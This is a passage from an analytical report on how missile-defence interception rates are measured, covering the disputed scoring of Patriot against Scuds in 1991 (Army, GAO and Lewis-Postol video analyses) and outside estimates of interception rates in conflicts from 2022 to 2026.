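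These definitions do not cover every outcome. If Patriot missed a warhead completely and it exploded in empty desert inside the defended area, the result was not a kill of either sort, but it was not "no kill" either, because the warhead caused no significant damage. A scorer who has only these three categories and no report of damage will be tempted to count such a case as a kill.

Duds also complicate the scoring, because a dud counts as a warhead kill only if Patriot caused the failure, and establishing that requires examining the warhead. The Army recovered four duds during the war, and the first landed in Israel before any Patriots were there, so Iraqi warheads could fail on their own. Hildreth also mentions eyewitness reports that some warheads contained only concrete.

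In its second and final study, released in April 1992, the Army scored 22 of the 44 engagements as warhead kills, 4 as mission kills and 18 as failures. It also marked two outcomes as unknown. Since the three categories already add up to 44, the two unknowns were presumably counted as failures.

Two of the mission kills were Scuds that Patriot had supposedly knocked off course, and the other two were warheads that exploded with reduced force. Sullivan and colleagues doubt that Patriot deflected the first two. If one of the 50-gram pellets from Patriot's warhead struck a 300-kilogram Scud warhead at 4 kilometres a second, it would change the Scud warhead's velocity by less than a metre a second and move its point of impact by less than about ten metres. Only a push from the blast itself, or damage that changed how the warhead flew, could deflect it further. The Army also had to know where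 a Scud would otherwise have landed to recognise a deflection, and Scuds that had broken up often spiralled down unpredictably.

### The records behind the scores

The Patriot system did not routinely record radar data, so an operator who wanted to preserve it had to press a button for a printout while missiles were arriving. Hildreth found printouts for only about 20 percent of the engagements that the Army claimed as warhead kills. The printout showed that a Patriot had exploded on its target in just one case.

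The operators' panel displayed a sign of success, but it was weak evidence of a kill. An interceptor in flight sends signals to the ground station until it explodes, and a symbol appeared on the panel if the signals stopped at the expected time. An on-time cutoff does not establish that a Scud's warhead was nearby. The interceptor explodes when its fuse, a small radar in the missile, senses an object close by, and the Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could do this at up to six times the miss distance required for a kill. He said that the chance of a kill at that range was extremely low or nil, but that the system would still record one. If the pellets spread evenly in all directions, a target six times as far away is hit by one thirty-sixth as many. A piece of a Scud's broken fuel tank, trailing behind the warhead, could also set off the fuse.

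Because the machines provided so little data, the Army relied on people's reports. One of its main sources was a summary that Army staff in Texas had compiled informally during the war for other purposes. Hildreth estimates that the Army used it to fill gaps in perhaps more than 80 percent of the cases. Yet in over 40 percent of the cases, the summary gave reason to doubt the Army's final score. Its total of warhead kills was also about 30 percent higher than the Army's, and the Army deserves some credit for not simply adopting the higher number.

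Hildreth explains his distrust of reports of this kind with the case of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Officers remembered the aircraft descending towards them, but the ship's radar tapes proved that it had been climbing. Without the tapes, investigators would have had only the crew's recollections. One operator pressed a wrong button 23 times and later reported pressing the right one a few times.

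The third source was the search for damage. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer did this search, making late visits to about a third of the sites. If his report had no entry for damage, the Army took that as proof that the warhead had not exploded. In one such case, American and Saudi officials had described a crater with Scud and Patriot debris in it. In another, Saudi officers had confirmed damage and journalists had seen a Scud or its fuel tank lying in the street. In about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the warhead was heading for open or thinly populated country, where an explosion might have had no witnesses.

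GAO reached much the same view of the first Army study in testimony to the House Government Operations Committee on 7 April 1992. The Patriot project manager had assumed that Scuds were destroyed unless someone found warhead damage, and his documents did not support his claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 percent of them.

Hildreth testified at the same hearing. The Army's own method required data for each step of an engagement, from the launch through tracking and firing to the state of the ground afterwards. He found some data for every step in only about a third of the claimed warhead kills, and he considered the data credible at every step in only one. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reports him telling the committee that the 1991 data would support a claim of only "one warhead kill". Hildreth was judging how much confidence the Army's data deserved, not estimating how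 many warheads Patriot destroyed in the war, and he acknowledged that further work might still prove the Army's claims right. He also noticed an engagement that the Army had scored as a failure but could have claimed under its own rules.

He also proposed adding the headings "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". This would have made the Army's total less impressive but much easier to interpret, because the existing scoring could count a recovered warhead full of holes and an engagement with no report of damage in the same way.

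### Eleven high-confidence kills

The second Army study graded its evidence as high, medium or low confidence. GAO reviewed the high-confidence kills in its September 1992 report, *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*.

These kills made up 25 percent of the engagements, or about 11. GAO found strong evidence for only 9 percent of the engagements, or about four. In those cases, somebody had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or the radar had tracked the Scud slowing dramatically, with debris in the air, after the interceptor exploded. The other 16 percent, about seven engagements, rested on two weak kinds of evidence, computer data indicating that a Patriot had come close and the absence of reported damage.

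GAO's percentages call for some caution because a widely available GAO abstract gives the 9 percent first as a share of Patriot launches and then, a few lines later, as a share of engagements. The share of engagements must be right, because the Christian Science Monitor reports that 158 Patriots were fired, and 9 percent of that would be about 14 strong cases, more than the total number of high-confidence kills.

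The evidence varies in strength across the four strong cases. Holes in a recovered warhead are very hard to explain without an interceptor. Debris on a radar screen is weaker evidence because most Scuds broke up on their own, although a sudden loss of speed just after the explosion strengthens it. Four is also a minimum, because GAO found only that the evidence from the other 40 engagements fell short of showing success, not that Patriot had failed in them.

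The Army's deputy project manager told GAO that the top grade, "high confidence", meant that the scorers were more confident of those outcomes than of the others, given the limited data. It did not mean that the Army was absolutely confident that the outcomes were correct. The other half of the 22 warhead kills, about 11 engagements, were graded only medium or low confidence, and the Army did not disclose how many received each grade.

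### Scoring the engagements from news videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had made the first public challenge to the Army's figures the previous winter. He pointed out that damage in Israel was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that Patriot did nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate.

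Postol then found evidence on individual engagements in news footage. Television crews in Tel Aviv, Riyadh and Dhahran had filmed many of the engagements, often from hotel roofs. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) worked out how to score them from the tapes.

A news camera took 30 frames a second. At an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres, where many of the first intercept attempts took place, a Scud flew at about 2 kilometres a second, so it moved nearly 70 metres from one frame to the next. A Patriot could destroy a warhead only from within 5 to 10 metres. At the Scud's speed, ordinary video could not show whether a Patriot had destroyed the warhead or narrowly missed it, but it could show a very large miss, and Lewis and Postol based their method on such misses.

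At night the interceptor is invisible once its motor has burned out, but its explosion shows up as a bright fireball for 10 to 15 frames. The fireball stays almost still because the air quickly stops the hot gas, so it serves as a fixed point for removing the effect of the camera operator's hand movements. Lewis and Postol froze the image on a large monitor and measured with a ruler how far the Scud moved between frames, which they called the jump distance. They then measured the gap between the warhead and the fireball's centre in the first frame that showed the fireball. *N* is that gap divided by the jump distance.

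The camera's distance and angle hardly matter when the gap is measured in jumps. The Patriot flew nearly head-on up the Scud's path, so the gap and the jump lie along almost the same line. A slanting view shortens both by about the same factor and leaves *N* almost unchanged.

The timing is still uncertain. The Patriot exploded at an unknown moment between the last frame without a fireball and the first frame with one, and after the explosion the Scud kept moving. Suppose it covered a fraction *x* of a jump in that time, where *x* is somewhere between 0 and 1, and let *J* be the true jump distance in metres. If the fireball lies well behind the Scud in the first frame, the distance between them at the moment of the explosion was

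true miss = (*N* − *x*) × *J*, which is at least (*N* − 1) × *J*

If the fireball lies ahead, the Scud was even further away when the Patriot exploded, and the miss is (*N* + *x*) × *J*.

Lewis and Postol called an intercept attempt a clear miss only if *N* was 3 or more. The true miss distance was then at least two jumps, or nearly 140 metres at high altitude. The air slows the Scud lower down, so a jump shrinks to about 33 metres at 3 kilometres, but two jumps are still about 66 metres, over six times the lethal distance. A slightly lower cutoff would have given the same results, because in every attempt the fireball either covered the warhead or was at least three jumps away.

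Where the fireball covered the warhead, Lewis and Postol recorded an overlap and did not estimate the miss distance. The fireballs on the tapes appear 50 to 400 metres across, far larger than the real ones, and nobody has settled why. A photograph from a Patriot test shows a fireball of about 25 metres. An overlap is therefore only a possible kill, because a Scud could be inside the bright patch on the tape and still be well beyond the reach of the pellets.

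The method can therefore confirm misses but not kills. Lewis and Postol scored the overlaps, and the engagements in which the tape did not catch the interception, by checking whether an object came out of the fireball on the same path, whether there was a flash on the ground when it landed, and whether anyone had reported extensive damage.

They found 32 intercept attempts, against up to 17 Scuds, on tapes that show both the Scud and the fireball. There were 24 clear misses and 8 overlaps. Two of the Scuds may be duplicates filmed from another location, which would leave 29 attempts. For another 12 Scuds the tapes show less, usually just the end of the flight. The table below sorts all 29 engagements (17 plus 12) by the best evidence of failure, using the case-by-case list that Sullivan and colleagues compiled.

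| Best evidence that the engagement failed | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| A flash on the ground, with no report of extensive damage | 11 |
| Only clear misses, but nobody filmed the landing | 4 |
| An overlap, after which an object continued on much the same path | 3 |
| An overlap, after which the warhead landed as a dud | 1 |
| Patriots apparently launched too late to reach the Scud | 1 |
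| A flash, but possibly outside the area Patriot defended | 1 |

Lewis and Postol scored the first 28 as failures and left the last one open. They found no evidence that Patriot had destroyed any warhead. In four cases a Scud looked different after an overlap, usually brighter, as if it were shedding more debris. They accepted these as hits but did not think Patriot had destroyed any of the four warheads.

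The evidence is much better for the entries at the top of the table than for those further down. The dud is the most debatable entry. The Army credited Patriot with the dud, which makes it a warhead kill under the Army's definition. Lewis and Postol replied that the fuse sat behind the explosive, so pellets could hardly have reached it without setting off the warhead, and an Israeli source told them that the fuse was defective, not damaged. Sullivan and colleagues had no independent information about the dud. On the public evidence, "unknown" would be a fairer score than "failure".

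### The objections and the replies

The Army did not use any of the tapes to score an engagement. It relied on a study by its White Sands Missile Range, which examined 140 tapes supplied by Raytheon and concluded that they could not yield useful information about Patriot's performance. White Sands films its own tests with several high-speed cameras. GAO (1992), a letter to a congressman about Postol's work, quoted experts who also contrasted the tapes with test footage, which they said is shot at 120 to 250 frames a second. They added that one camera cannot measure a distance in three dimensions, and that an edited tape may splice two engagements together.

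The method already allows for the cameras' limitations. A slow camera in one position cannot measure the distance of a miss, but it can set a lower limit on it. Because the footage shows only two dimensions, the method can mistake a miss for a possible kill, but not the reverse. An explosion on the Scud's path appears on that path from every angle, but an explosion off to one side may also appear to be on it.

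Splicing is a real danger because most of the tapes at White Sands came from edited news broadcasts. Lewis and Postol used uncut originals where they could get them, but the footage of one engagement they scored has a cut between the second interception attempt and the flash on the ground. In that case, reports of extensive damage support the score.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at CSIS, argued at the 1992 hearing that a real kill might look like a miss on tape. To kill a Scud, a Patriot must explode slightly in front of it, because the Scud outruns any pellets that start from behind. By the camera's next frame, the Scud will usually have flown past the explosion, so the fireball appears behind it. Zimmerman was right about how a kill would look, but by that frame the Scud can have moved at most one jump (the distance it travels between frames), and a clear miss requires a gap of three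 jumps.

Zimmerman also used the fireball to measure distances on the tapes, assuming it was 8.8 metres across. The experts GAO quoted used a similar figure of about ten metres. On that scale, some clear misses would have been close enough for a kill. At a meeting in May 1993, Zimmerman withdrew this analysis and accepted that the fireballs were far larger.

Another objection was that the jumps would appear very short if the camera looked almost straight up the Scud's path, so three of them might represent less than the lethal distance. From that angle, however, a fireball near the warhead would cover it for several frames, and the method would record an overlap. Only one of the 32 attempts came close to this geometry.

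Zimmerman raised a more fundamental challenge, suggesting that the bright object on the tapes might be part of the missile's body rather than the warhead. Lewis and Postol answered by measuring how fast it fell. Drag slows an object less if it is heavy for its width, which engineers express as the ballistic coefficient, the weight divided by the product of the frontal area and the drag coefficient. For the leading object in several engagements, Lewis and Postol calculated about 1,000 pounds per square foot, give or take 200. An intact warhead section should have about 1,200, and an empty fuel tank only 100 to 300. The objects on the tapes took about 12 seconds to fall from 11 kilometres, compared with an expected 10 or so for the warhead and 25 to 50 for the tank.

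Nobody has fully explained why the warhead was bright enough to see. Lewis and Postol thought air friction could explain it. Sullivan and colleagues disagree and suspect that something was burning, perhaps leaking fuel or paint. O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the review's six authors, wrote in a postscript that he had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead, but supported the conclusions about the value of the tapes. Even if the real warhead was invisible and flying further ahead, nearly all the clear misses would still be misses, because in all but two of them the fireball was well behind the bright object, and so even further behind anything in front of it.

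The flashes on the ground matter most, because 11 engagements were scored as failures because of them, without any report of extensive damage. Zimmerman argued that a flash could also come from leftover fuel, or from a dud warhead or a piece of the missile's body hitting the ground at high speed. He had seen flashes in tests of an anti-tank missile that carries no explosive.

Sullivan and colleagues give several reasons for thinking the flashes were exploding warheads. The Scuds' explosive contained powdered aluminium, which keeps burning in the air for a tenth of a second or longer after detonation, long enough to appear in several frames. Fuel is a poor explanation because the tanks fell far behind the warhead once a Scud had broken up. On the better tapes, the cameras followed ten Scuds to the ground, or nearly so, and nine ended in a flash. The tenth, the dud that the Army recovered,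 produced none. This is the best evidence because its warhead is known not to have exploded, but it is only one case. The energies also favour an explosion over an impact as the source of the flashes. The figures in the review imply that the impact of a 300-kilogram warhead releases about 74 megajoules, one fifteenth of the 1,100 megajoules in its explosive.

Critics also noted that if a battery fires three interceptors at each Scud, two-thirds of the interceptors will miss even if every Scud is intercepted. This is a good reason not to treat the 24 clear misses in 32 attempts as Patriot's failure rate. The table above is not affected, because it counts engagements.

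Robert Stein, a Raytheon systems engineer who had been answering Postol since 1992, replied to the review with two co-authors in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999). They argue that Lewis and Postol's criteria make it almost impossible for an engagement to count as a success, and that extensive ground damage supports a score of failure in only 8 of the 29 engagements. Both points have some merit. If Patriot wrecked a Scud's explosive without breaking up the warhead, the Scud could come out of the fireball on the same path, land without a flash, and still be scored as a failure. That criticism applies to the overlaps in the lower half of the table and to the dud. It does not apply to the 11 engagements that ended in a flash, unless something other than warheads caused the flashes.

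### Why the two scores cannot both be right

The Army counted 18 failures in the whole war, while Lewis and Postol counted 28 in the filmed engagements alone. Even if every unfilmed engagement was a success, the total would be ten more than the Army's, or eight more if the two possible duplicates are dropped.

Sullivan and colleagues then excluded every engagement that had neither extensive ground damage nor a flash, leaving the 19 in the top two rows of the table, one more than the Army's total number of failures. A difference of one would not be enough to refute the Army's score, because the figure of 44 engagements could be off by two, and a 59 percent success rate in 46 engagements would mean about 19 failures. The Army may also have scored two of the 19 as mission kills by deflection. But either explanation would require practically all of the other 25 engagements to have been successes.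 If each had the Army's 59 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least 24 successes in 25 would be about 3 in 100,000.

The contradiction depends on the flashes. The eight engagements with extensive ground damage would not create one on their own, since eight failures fit easily within 18. Defending the Army's score therefore requires explaining what the flashes were, and according to Sullivan and colleagues, nobody has offered an explanation that fits the rest of the evidence.

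Israel's wartime studies also suggest a very low score. The Army's 40 percent for Israel comes to about six successes in 16 engagements. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence journalist, told the 1992 hearing that the Israeli studies found at most one or two warhead kills. Moshe Arens and Dan Shomron, Israel's defence minister and chief of staff during the war, later said on Israeli television that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Israel had searched the ground after each attack much faster and more thoroughly than the Americans could in Saudi Arabia. But it had not published the studies, so these figures come from interviews.

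Sullivan and colleagues conclude that Patriot's performance was very poor and that a fresh analysis of the tapes would be extremely unlikely to change this. They acknowledge that they reviewed the method in detail but did not measure the tapes themselves, so they cannot vouch for Lewis and Postol's numbers, or for the quality of the damage reports and other evidence that the two added. Only one critic, Zimmerman, seems to have tried to analyse the tapes independently, using the ruler he later withdrew. The panel also had no access to the Army's score for any particular Scud, so it could show that at least one of the two totals was wrong, but not in which engagements the scorers disagreed.

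### The call to release the scores

The obvious next step was to compare the two lists. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to carry out a joint study of the tapes and the secret Army data. The Defense Department declined in May, saying that another independent review would add little to what it knew about Patriot in the war and would be of little use for future upgrades. In 1999 Sullivan and colleagues asked only for the Army's score and confidence grade for each Scud. These would be enough to show whether the Army had counted the engagements with flashes as high-confidence kills, which would be alarming, or as low-confidence ones.

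They also concluded that in later wars, the office that buys a weapon and the company that makes it should not be the only ones to study its performance afterwards, because they have too much at stake, however honest and skilled they are. The same people are indispensable during the war. Once Raytheon and the Army saw Scuds breaking up, they rewrote Patriot's software at impressive speed, which no outsider could have done.

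The panel did not blame the crews for the missing data, since their job was to keep the batteries working. It recommended sending technical staff with each new weapon, mainly to collect and preserve evidence, because people with other main duties would not have time for it in combat. It also recommended treating a weapon's first war as a continuation of its testing. Patriot had passed its prewar tests against missile targets, but the Scuds it met in 1991 broke up as they descended.

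## Interception rates claimed in the wars since 2022

Lewis and Postol had to rely on news videotapes to study the 1991 Gulf War. Today people film missiles on their phones and post the videos within minutes, and companies sell satellite images of the places where missiles land. But the defending army, which usually announces the success rate, still keeps the best evidence from outsiders: the radar tracks, the interceptor data and the list of missiles its crews chose to ignore. Outsiders have to estimate the rate from evidence that an army cannot easily hide.

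### What outsiders can count

The number of launches is the largest possible denominator for an interception rate. Only the attacker knows for certain what it fired, and it may lie. Other evidence comes from satellites, which detect nearly all launches of large missiles, from residents' videos of some launches, and from totals announced by governments on both sides. On 16 May 2023 Ukraine claimed to have shot down 18 missiles, including six Kinzhals, which are air-launched Russian ballistic missiles. According to Norsk Luftvern's *Patriot Missile Systems* (2025), Russia's defence minister replied that only two Kinzhals had been fired. If he was right, at least four of the six claims were wrong. Wreckage from more than two Kinzhals would disprove his count, but the two governments' statements alone cannot settle the dispute.

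A crater, or a video of an explosion on the ground, is good evidence that something got through. *That is all* (2025) recounts that after Yemeni insurgents fired missiles at Riyadh's airport in 2017, the defenders were credited with a successful interception, but satellite images contradicted this. According to the same article, when Iran attacked Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, in June 2025, officials praised the defence at first, but the Pentagon later admitted that one missile had hit the base.

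The number of identified impacts is usually a minimum, because missiles that fall in the sea, in the desert or inside a closed base may leave no public trace, and wartime censors have good reasons to suppress pictures that would help the enemy correct its aim. The count can also be too high, because a large piece of debris from a successful interception can dig a hole or start a fire, and a distant observer may mistake it for a warhead. If an interceptor destroys a decoy and the army counts it as a missile, both the number of successes and the denominator of the interception rate are too high.

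Casualty reports are harder to suppress than pictures of craters, but they are weaker evidence of how well interceptors performed. Michael Armstrong, who studies missile defence statistics at Brock University in Canada, counts 20 people killed by missiles in Israel during the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 4.1 for every hundred missiles. Cicurel (2026) reports in *The Eroding Shield* that one missile killed nine people when it struck a residential area in Beit Shemesh on 1 March. Without that missile, Armstrong's rate would be little more than half as high. Shelters, warhead size and luck all affect the number of deaths, so a low death rate does not establish a high interception rate.

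Outsiders can also count interceptors. The number fired is an upper limit on the number of kills, unless one interceptor destroys two missiles. But videos rarely show every launch. *Shallow Ramparts*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, counts 39 launches of THAAD, an American high-altitude interceptor, in videos of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the defenders had used more than 150, so the videos showed about a quarter of the launches at most.

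### Iran's attack of October 2024

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired a large salvo of ballistic missiles at Israel in an operation it called True Promise II. *A Firstful of Interceptors*, a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, reconstructs the defence from official statements, a list of impacts collected by the researchers Steve Fetter and David Wright, and a video by the Jordanian photographer Zaid al-Abbadi. Facing west from a suburb of Amman, al-Abbadi filmed Israeli interceptors flying out over his head to meet the missiles in space, and then the surviving missiles coming down towards Israel.

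| Stage | Missiles | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | About 200 | American and Iranian statements | The round number is close to the truth |
| Detected by Israel | About 180 | Israeli statements | The missing 20 failed while their engines were burning |
| Seen arriving | 165 | Abbadi's video | The count includes every missile once |
| Stopped in midcourse | 15 | 180 minus 165 | None of the 15 failed by itself |
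| Landed | About 45 | Videos and reports of impacts | No impact went unnoticed |

The assumption about the missing 20 missiles has some independent support. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that American satellites saw every launch, while Israeli radars saw only the missiles that climbed high enough. Researchers also worked out where people in Iran had filmed the launches. Four of the 45 or 46 missiles in the videos failed, or about 9 percent. This is close to the 10 percent implied by the official totals, but four failures is a small number and the videos do not follow each missile until its engine stops.

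The figure of 15 midcourse kills is less certain because it is a small difference between two large counts. If the analyst miscounted the arriving missiles by five, the number of kills could be 10 or 20, which is 6 or 11 percent of the 180. An Israeli spokesman also once said that there had been "more than" 180. The blog calls its estimate generous because some of the 15 may have broken down in space, but the estimate is a maximum only if both counts are right.

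The video shows 18 launches of Arrow-3, Israel's interceptor for use in space, and the US Navy said it had fired a dozen interceptors and destroyed "a handful" of missiles. The blog assumes that all twelve Navy interceptors were also midcourse interceptors, although the Navy mentioned a combination of weapons. On that assumption, the defenders used 30 interceptors to stop at most 15 missiles, so at most 50 percent of interceptors succeeded and at most 8 percent of the missiles Israel detected were stopped. If the defenders aimed two interceptors at each of 15 missiles, the success rate could be 100 percent of engagements. The blog calls this more likely but describes it as a guess.

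Shorter-range interceptors then faced the remaining 165 missiles. About 45 landed, so roughly 73 percent did not. The blog estimates that the defence was 80 percent effective around Tel Aviv but only 65 percent effective at Nevatim, a southern air base that about half the missiles targeted. The number of missiles may have overwhelmed the defenders there. The defenders may also have let some missiles fall, since an air base has a lot of open ground. FPRI reports that 32 missiles got through at Nevatim without damaging any aircraft, so letting some fall would have been reasonable.

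Fetter and Wright consider Tel Aviv the better measure because the defenders would have tried to stop every missile heading for a crowded city. Even there, the estimate changes by two or three percentage points if it includes one missile that came down in the sea near the headquarters of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. That missile did no damage and the press did not report it, but it appears in videos on social media. The blog also assumes that no missile broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Some of the flashes in Abbadi's video might be missiles breaking up, in which case the interceptors stopped fewer missiles than the blog estimates.

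### The twelve days of June 2025

Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel in June 2025, and analysts have identified 50 to 60 impacts, according to FPRI. Between 88 and 90 percent of the missiles therefore caused no identified impact. EurAsian Times' *From 90% To 65%* cites a similar New York Times count made during the fighting, when nearly 40 of about 400 missiles had gotten through.

This figure includes missiles that broke down or missed, so it differs from the interception rate, but only slightly if Iran's missiles were as reliable as they had been in October. If 50 had failed, 450 would have arrived, and 87 to 89 percent of those would have caused no identified impact. Missiles that fell unnoticed in open country could make a larger difference, but nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many there were.

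The average also hides days when the rate was lower. A senior Israeli intelligence official told NBC News that the defenders had intercepted only about 65 percent of missiles over 24 hours, compared with nearly 90 percent the day before. A single day's figure is based on far fewer missiles than the figure for the whole war, so some of the drop could be chance. But the recent figure is more useful than the average to people deciding whether to sleep in a shelter.

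The improvement since October could have happened without better interceptors. Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers and sealing the tunnels where Iran kept its missiles, so no salvo in June was as large as the one in October. The United States had also sent two THAAD batteries. A defence is more successful when fewer missiles arrive at once, even if each interceptor has the same chance of hitting.

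### Ukraine's published tallies

Ukraine's official claims give a much lower rate for ballistic missiles. *Successful Ukrainian Iskander-M, Kinzhal Interceptions Plummet Due Missile Upgrades* (thumkar, 2026), a post on a personal blog, compiles these claims from September 2022 to October 2025. By its tally, Russia launched 939 Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles, and Ukraine reported intercepting 227 of them, or 24 percent. The tally is second-hand, so the exact numbers need checking against the original Ukrainian statements.

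Like the outside estimate for Iron Dome in 2014, this rate counts missiles aimed at places that had no suitable defence. If Patriot batteries covered a third of the targets and stopped 70 percent of the missiles aimed at those targets, the national rate would be only 23 percent. Ukraine's 24 percent and Israel's 88 to 90 percent therefore cannot show which country has the better interceptors. Thumkar also thinks the rate rose as Ukraine received more Patriots and then fell sharply when Russia upgraded its missiles. If so, a three-year average may not describe any particular month.

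Ukraine's published rate of 24 percent is somewhat more believable because it does not make the country's army look good. But Ukraine also has a reason to publicise a low rate, since it wants its allies to send more Patriots.

Lee, in a personal newsletter, repeats another Ukrainian tally of 2,429 interceptions out of 9,590 missiles of every kind between February 2022 and August 2024, or 25 percent. This total combines ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and are generally easier to shoot down. Its closeness to thumkar's 24 percent does not mean that Ukraine stopped both kinds equally often. The two tallies also cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other would not give a rate for cruise missiles.

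### Pooling drones with missiles

Combining different weapons can make a defence look good even when it often fails against the most dangerous ones. Armstrong reports that Arab states near the Persian Gulf counted about 4,900 Iranian attacks in the first four weeks of the 2026 war, of which one fifth were missiles and the rest drones. Suppose the defenders stopped 95 percent of the drones and 70 percent of the missiles. The pooled rate would be

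0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 70 = 90 percent

A government could truthfully announce that it had stopped 90 percent of 4,900 attacks. Of the 490 that got through, 294 would be missiles and 196 would be drones. Someone responsible for a building that can survive a drone but not a ballistic missile needs to know the interception rate for missiles, which is 70 percent, and cannot calculate it from the overall rate.

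The pooled rate can even rise while the defence gets worse against both drones and missiles. Suppose the attacker runs short of launchers, so missiles fall from 20 to 5 percent of the attacks, and the tired defenders now stop only 94 percent of the drones and 68 percent of the missiles. The pooled rate is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 68, or about 93 percent, three points higher than before. Such a change is realistic. Iran fired over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Cicurel, but averaged fewer than 30 a day in the second week.

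By 10 March, the United Arab Emirates claimed to have stopped 94 percent of drones and 99 percent of missiles. Because it published the two rates separately, readers can see that the claimed rate was lower for drones, although the evidence for both rates is not public.

The success rate for the defence against Iran's first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024, depends on which weapons are counted. According to FPRI, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, and about nine of the ballistic missiles got through. If nothing else did, 97 percent of the 320 weapons were stopped or failed. For ballistic missiles alone, the figure is about 93 percent. American officials also said that around half of the ballistic missiles failed on the way. Excluding those 60 leaves 60 missiles, of which 51 did not get through, or 85 percent. Only this last figure comes close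 to measuring the defence against ballistic missiles.

Armies sometimes publish only a pooled number of successes. TWZ's *Army downed more than 1400 Iranian missiles and drones in Epic Fury* reports a US Army total that combines the June 2025 war with Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 campaign. Readers cannot calculate a success rate from this total without knowing how many missiles and drones the Army tried to shoot down.

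### "Over 90 percent" in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In a March report for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank, Cicurel wrote that American, Israeli and Arab defences had intercepted over 90 percent of the missiles and drones Iran fired. JINSA has a stake in this account because it had campaigned since 2018 for the change in American command arrangements that, according to the report, made the joint defence possible.

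Cicurel's own counts allow a partial check of his claim. Iran had launched roughly 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles. He lists over 90 hits by ballistic missiles and more than 180 by drones, about 6 and 5 percent of the launches of each type. Around 95 percent of Iran's weapons therefore caused no recorded hit, which is consistent with his claim.

A weapon that caused no recorded hit may not have been intercepted. If 10 percent of the ballistic missiles failed soon after launch, as in October 2024, about 156 of them did not need to be intercepted. Subtracting these and the 90 hits means the defenders could have shot down at most 84 percent of the ballistic missiles Iran fired. The claim of over 90 percent could still be right if the missiles were more reliable this time, or if the total came from radars that did not detect the early failures. A reader would have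 to know how JINSA counted launches to tell.

The report also says that drones evaded interception more often than ballistic missiles did. Its counts do not show this, because Iran launched about 2.4 times as many drones as ballistic missiles, and the drones caused only twice as many hits. The Emirates' separate rates support the statement, so it may be true in some places and false for the region as a whole.

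Cluster warheads create a bigger difficulty because they affect what counts as an interception. More than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel carried them, according to the Israeli military. Each warhead releases 24 to 80 small bombs at high altitude. An interceptor that strikes after the release may destroy the missile and still leave the bombs to fall on a town. An army will record this as a success if it counts missiles struck, but not if it counts weapons kept off the defended area.

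In the first two weeks, only 3 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. From 13 to 22 March, the average was about 27 percent. Cicurel attributes the increase mostly to cluster bombs, some of which Israel chose not to shoot at to save interceptors. An average for the whole war would hide most of the increase. If four fifths of the missiles arrived in the earlier period, the combined hit rate would be 0.80 × 3 + 0.20 × 27, or about 8 percent, and the government could still announce that 92 percent had not hit a populated area.

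Armstrong coincidentally gives the same interception rate, 92 percent, for Israel over the first four weeks, and says it was "reportedly" achieved. At that rate, the interceptors would not have stopped 36 of about 450 missiles. He counts at least nine large warheads and 150 cluster bombs that hit populated areas. Subtracting the nine warheads leaves 27 missiles. The 150 bombs could be the full load of two of these or a few strays from each of the 27. His counts are therefore compatible with 92 percent, but also with a somewhat lower rate if more missiles had landed in open country.

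Armstrong infers from the 92 percent rate that almost all of Iran's missiles were accurate enough to need intercepting. This follows only if the rate is a share of all the missiles that arrived. Israel has left rockets heading for open ground out of its Iron Dome figures, and if it did the same here, the rate is not evidence of how many Iranian missiles were accurate.

In July, after a ceasefire had broken down, Park wrote for CSIS in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates had been "high—though not perfect". This is probably true but very hard to test, because Park gives no denominator and no criterion for "high", which could describe both 75 and 98 percent. He is more specific about the remaining American stocks, which he puts at under 1,000 interceptors for Patriot and about 250 for THAAD. Forever Wars' *The Math Behind The U.S. Defeat in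 Iran* calculates from CSIS data that the United States had used about 66 percent of its Patriots and 40 percent of its THAADs in five months. These percentages show that the defence used a large share of the stock, but not how well it worked.

### The July losses in Jordan

In July 2026 an Iranian strike on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan killed two American soldiers and left another missing. Gokmen (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, quotes several officials on the defence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces had shot down almost all the missiles and "one leaked through". A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the defenders had defeated dozens of missiles and drones on 17 July but "a few got through". President Trump said "we've stopped almost everything" and blamed unnamed "other operators" for the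 loss in Jordan.

Rubio's count of one missile and the spokesman's "a few" can both be right, because Rubio was describing the fatal strike and the spokesman was describing a day of attacks across the region. Neither gave an interception rate. If the "dozens" intercepted were 24 and the "few" that got through were four, the defenders stopped 86 percent. If the numbers were 60 and three, they stopped 95 percent. The spokesman also counted missiles and drones together, so the rate for missiles alone could be much lower than either figure.

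The choice of period also matters. According to the CBS News report that Gokmen summarises, missiles had directly hit the same base twice in the previous 48 hours and wounded dozens of Americans. Counting only the last strike makes the failure look like an isolated accident. CBS also pointed out that a missile can get through because the defenders do not detect it in time. Any rate calculated from engagements would omit such a missile, since nobody fired at it.

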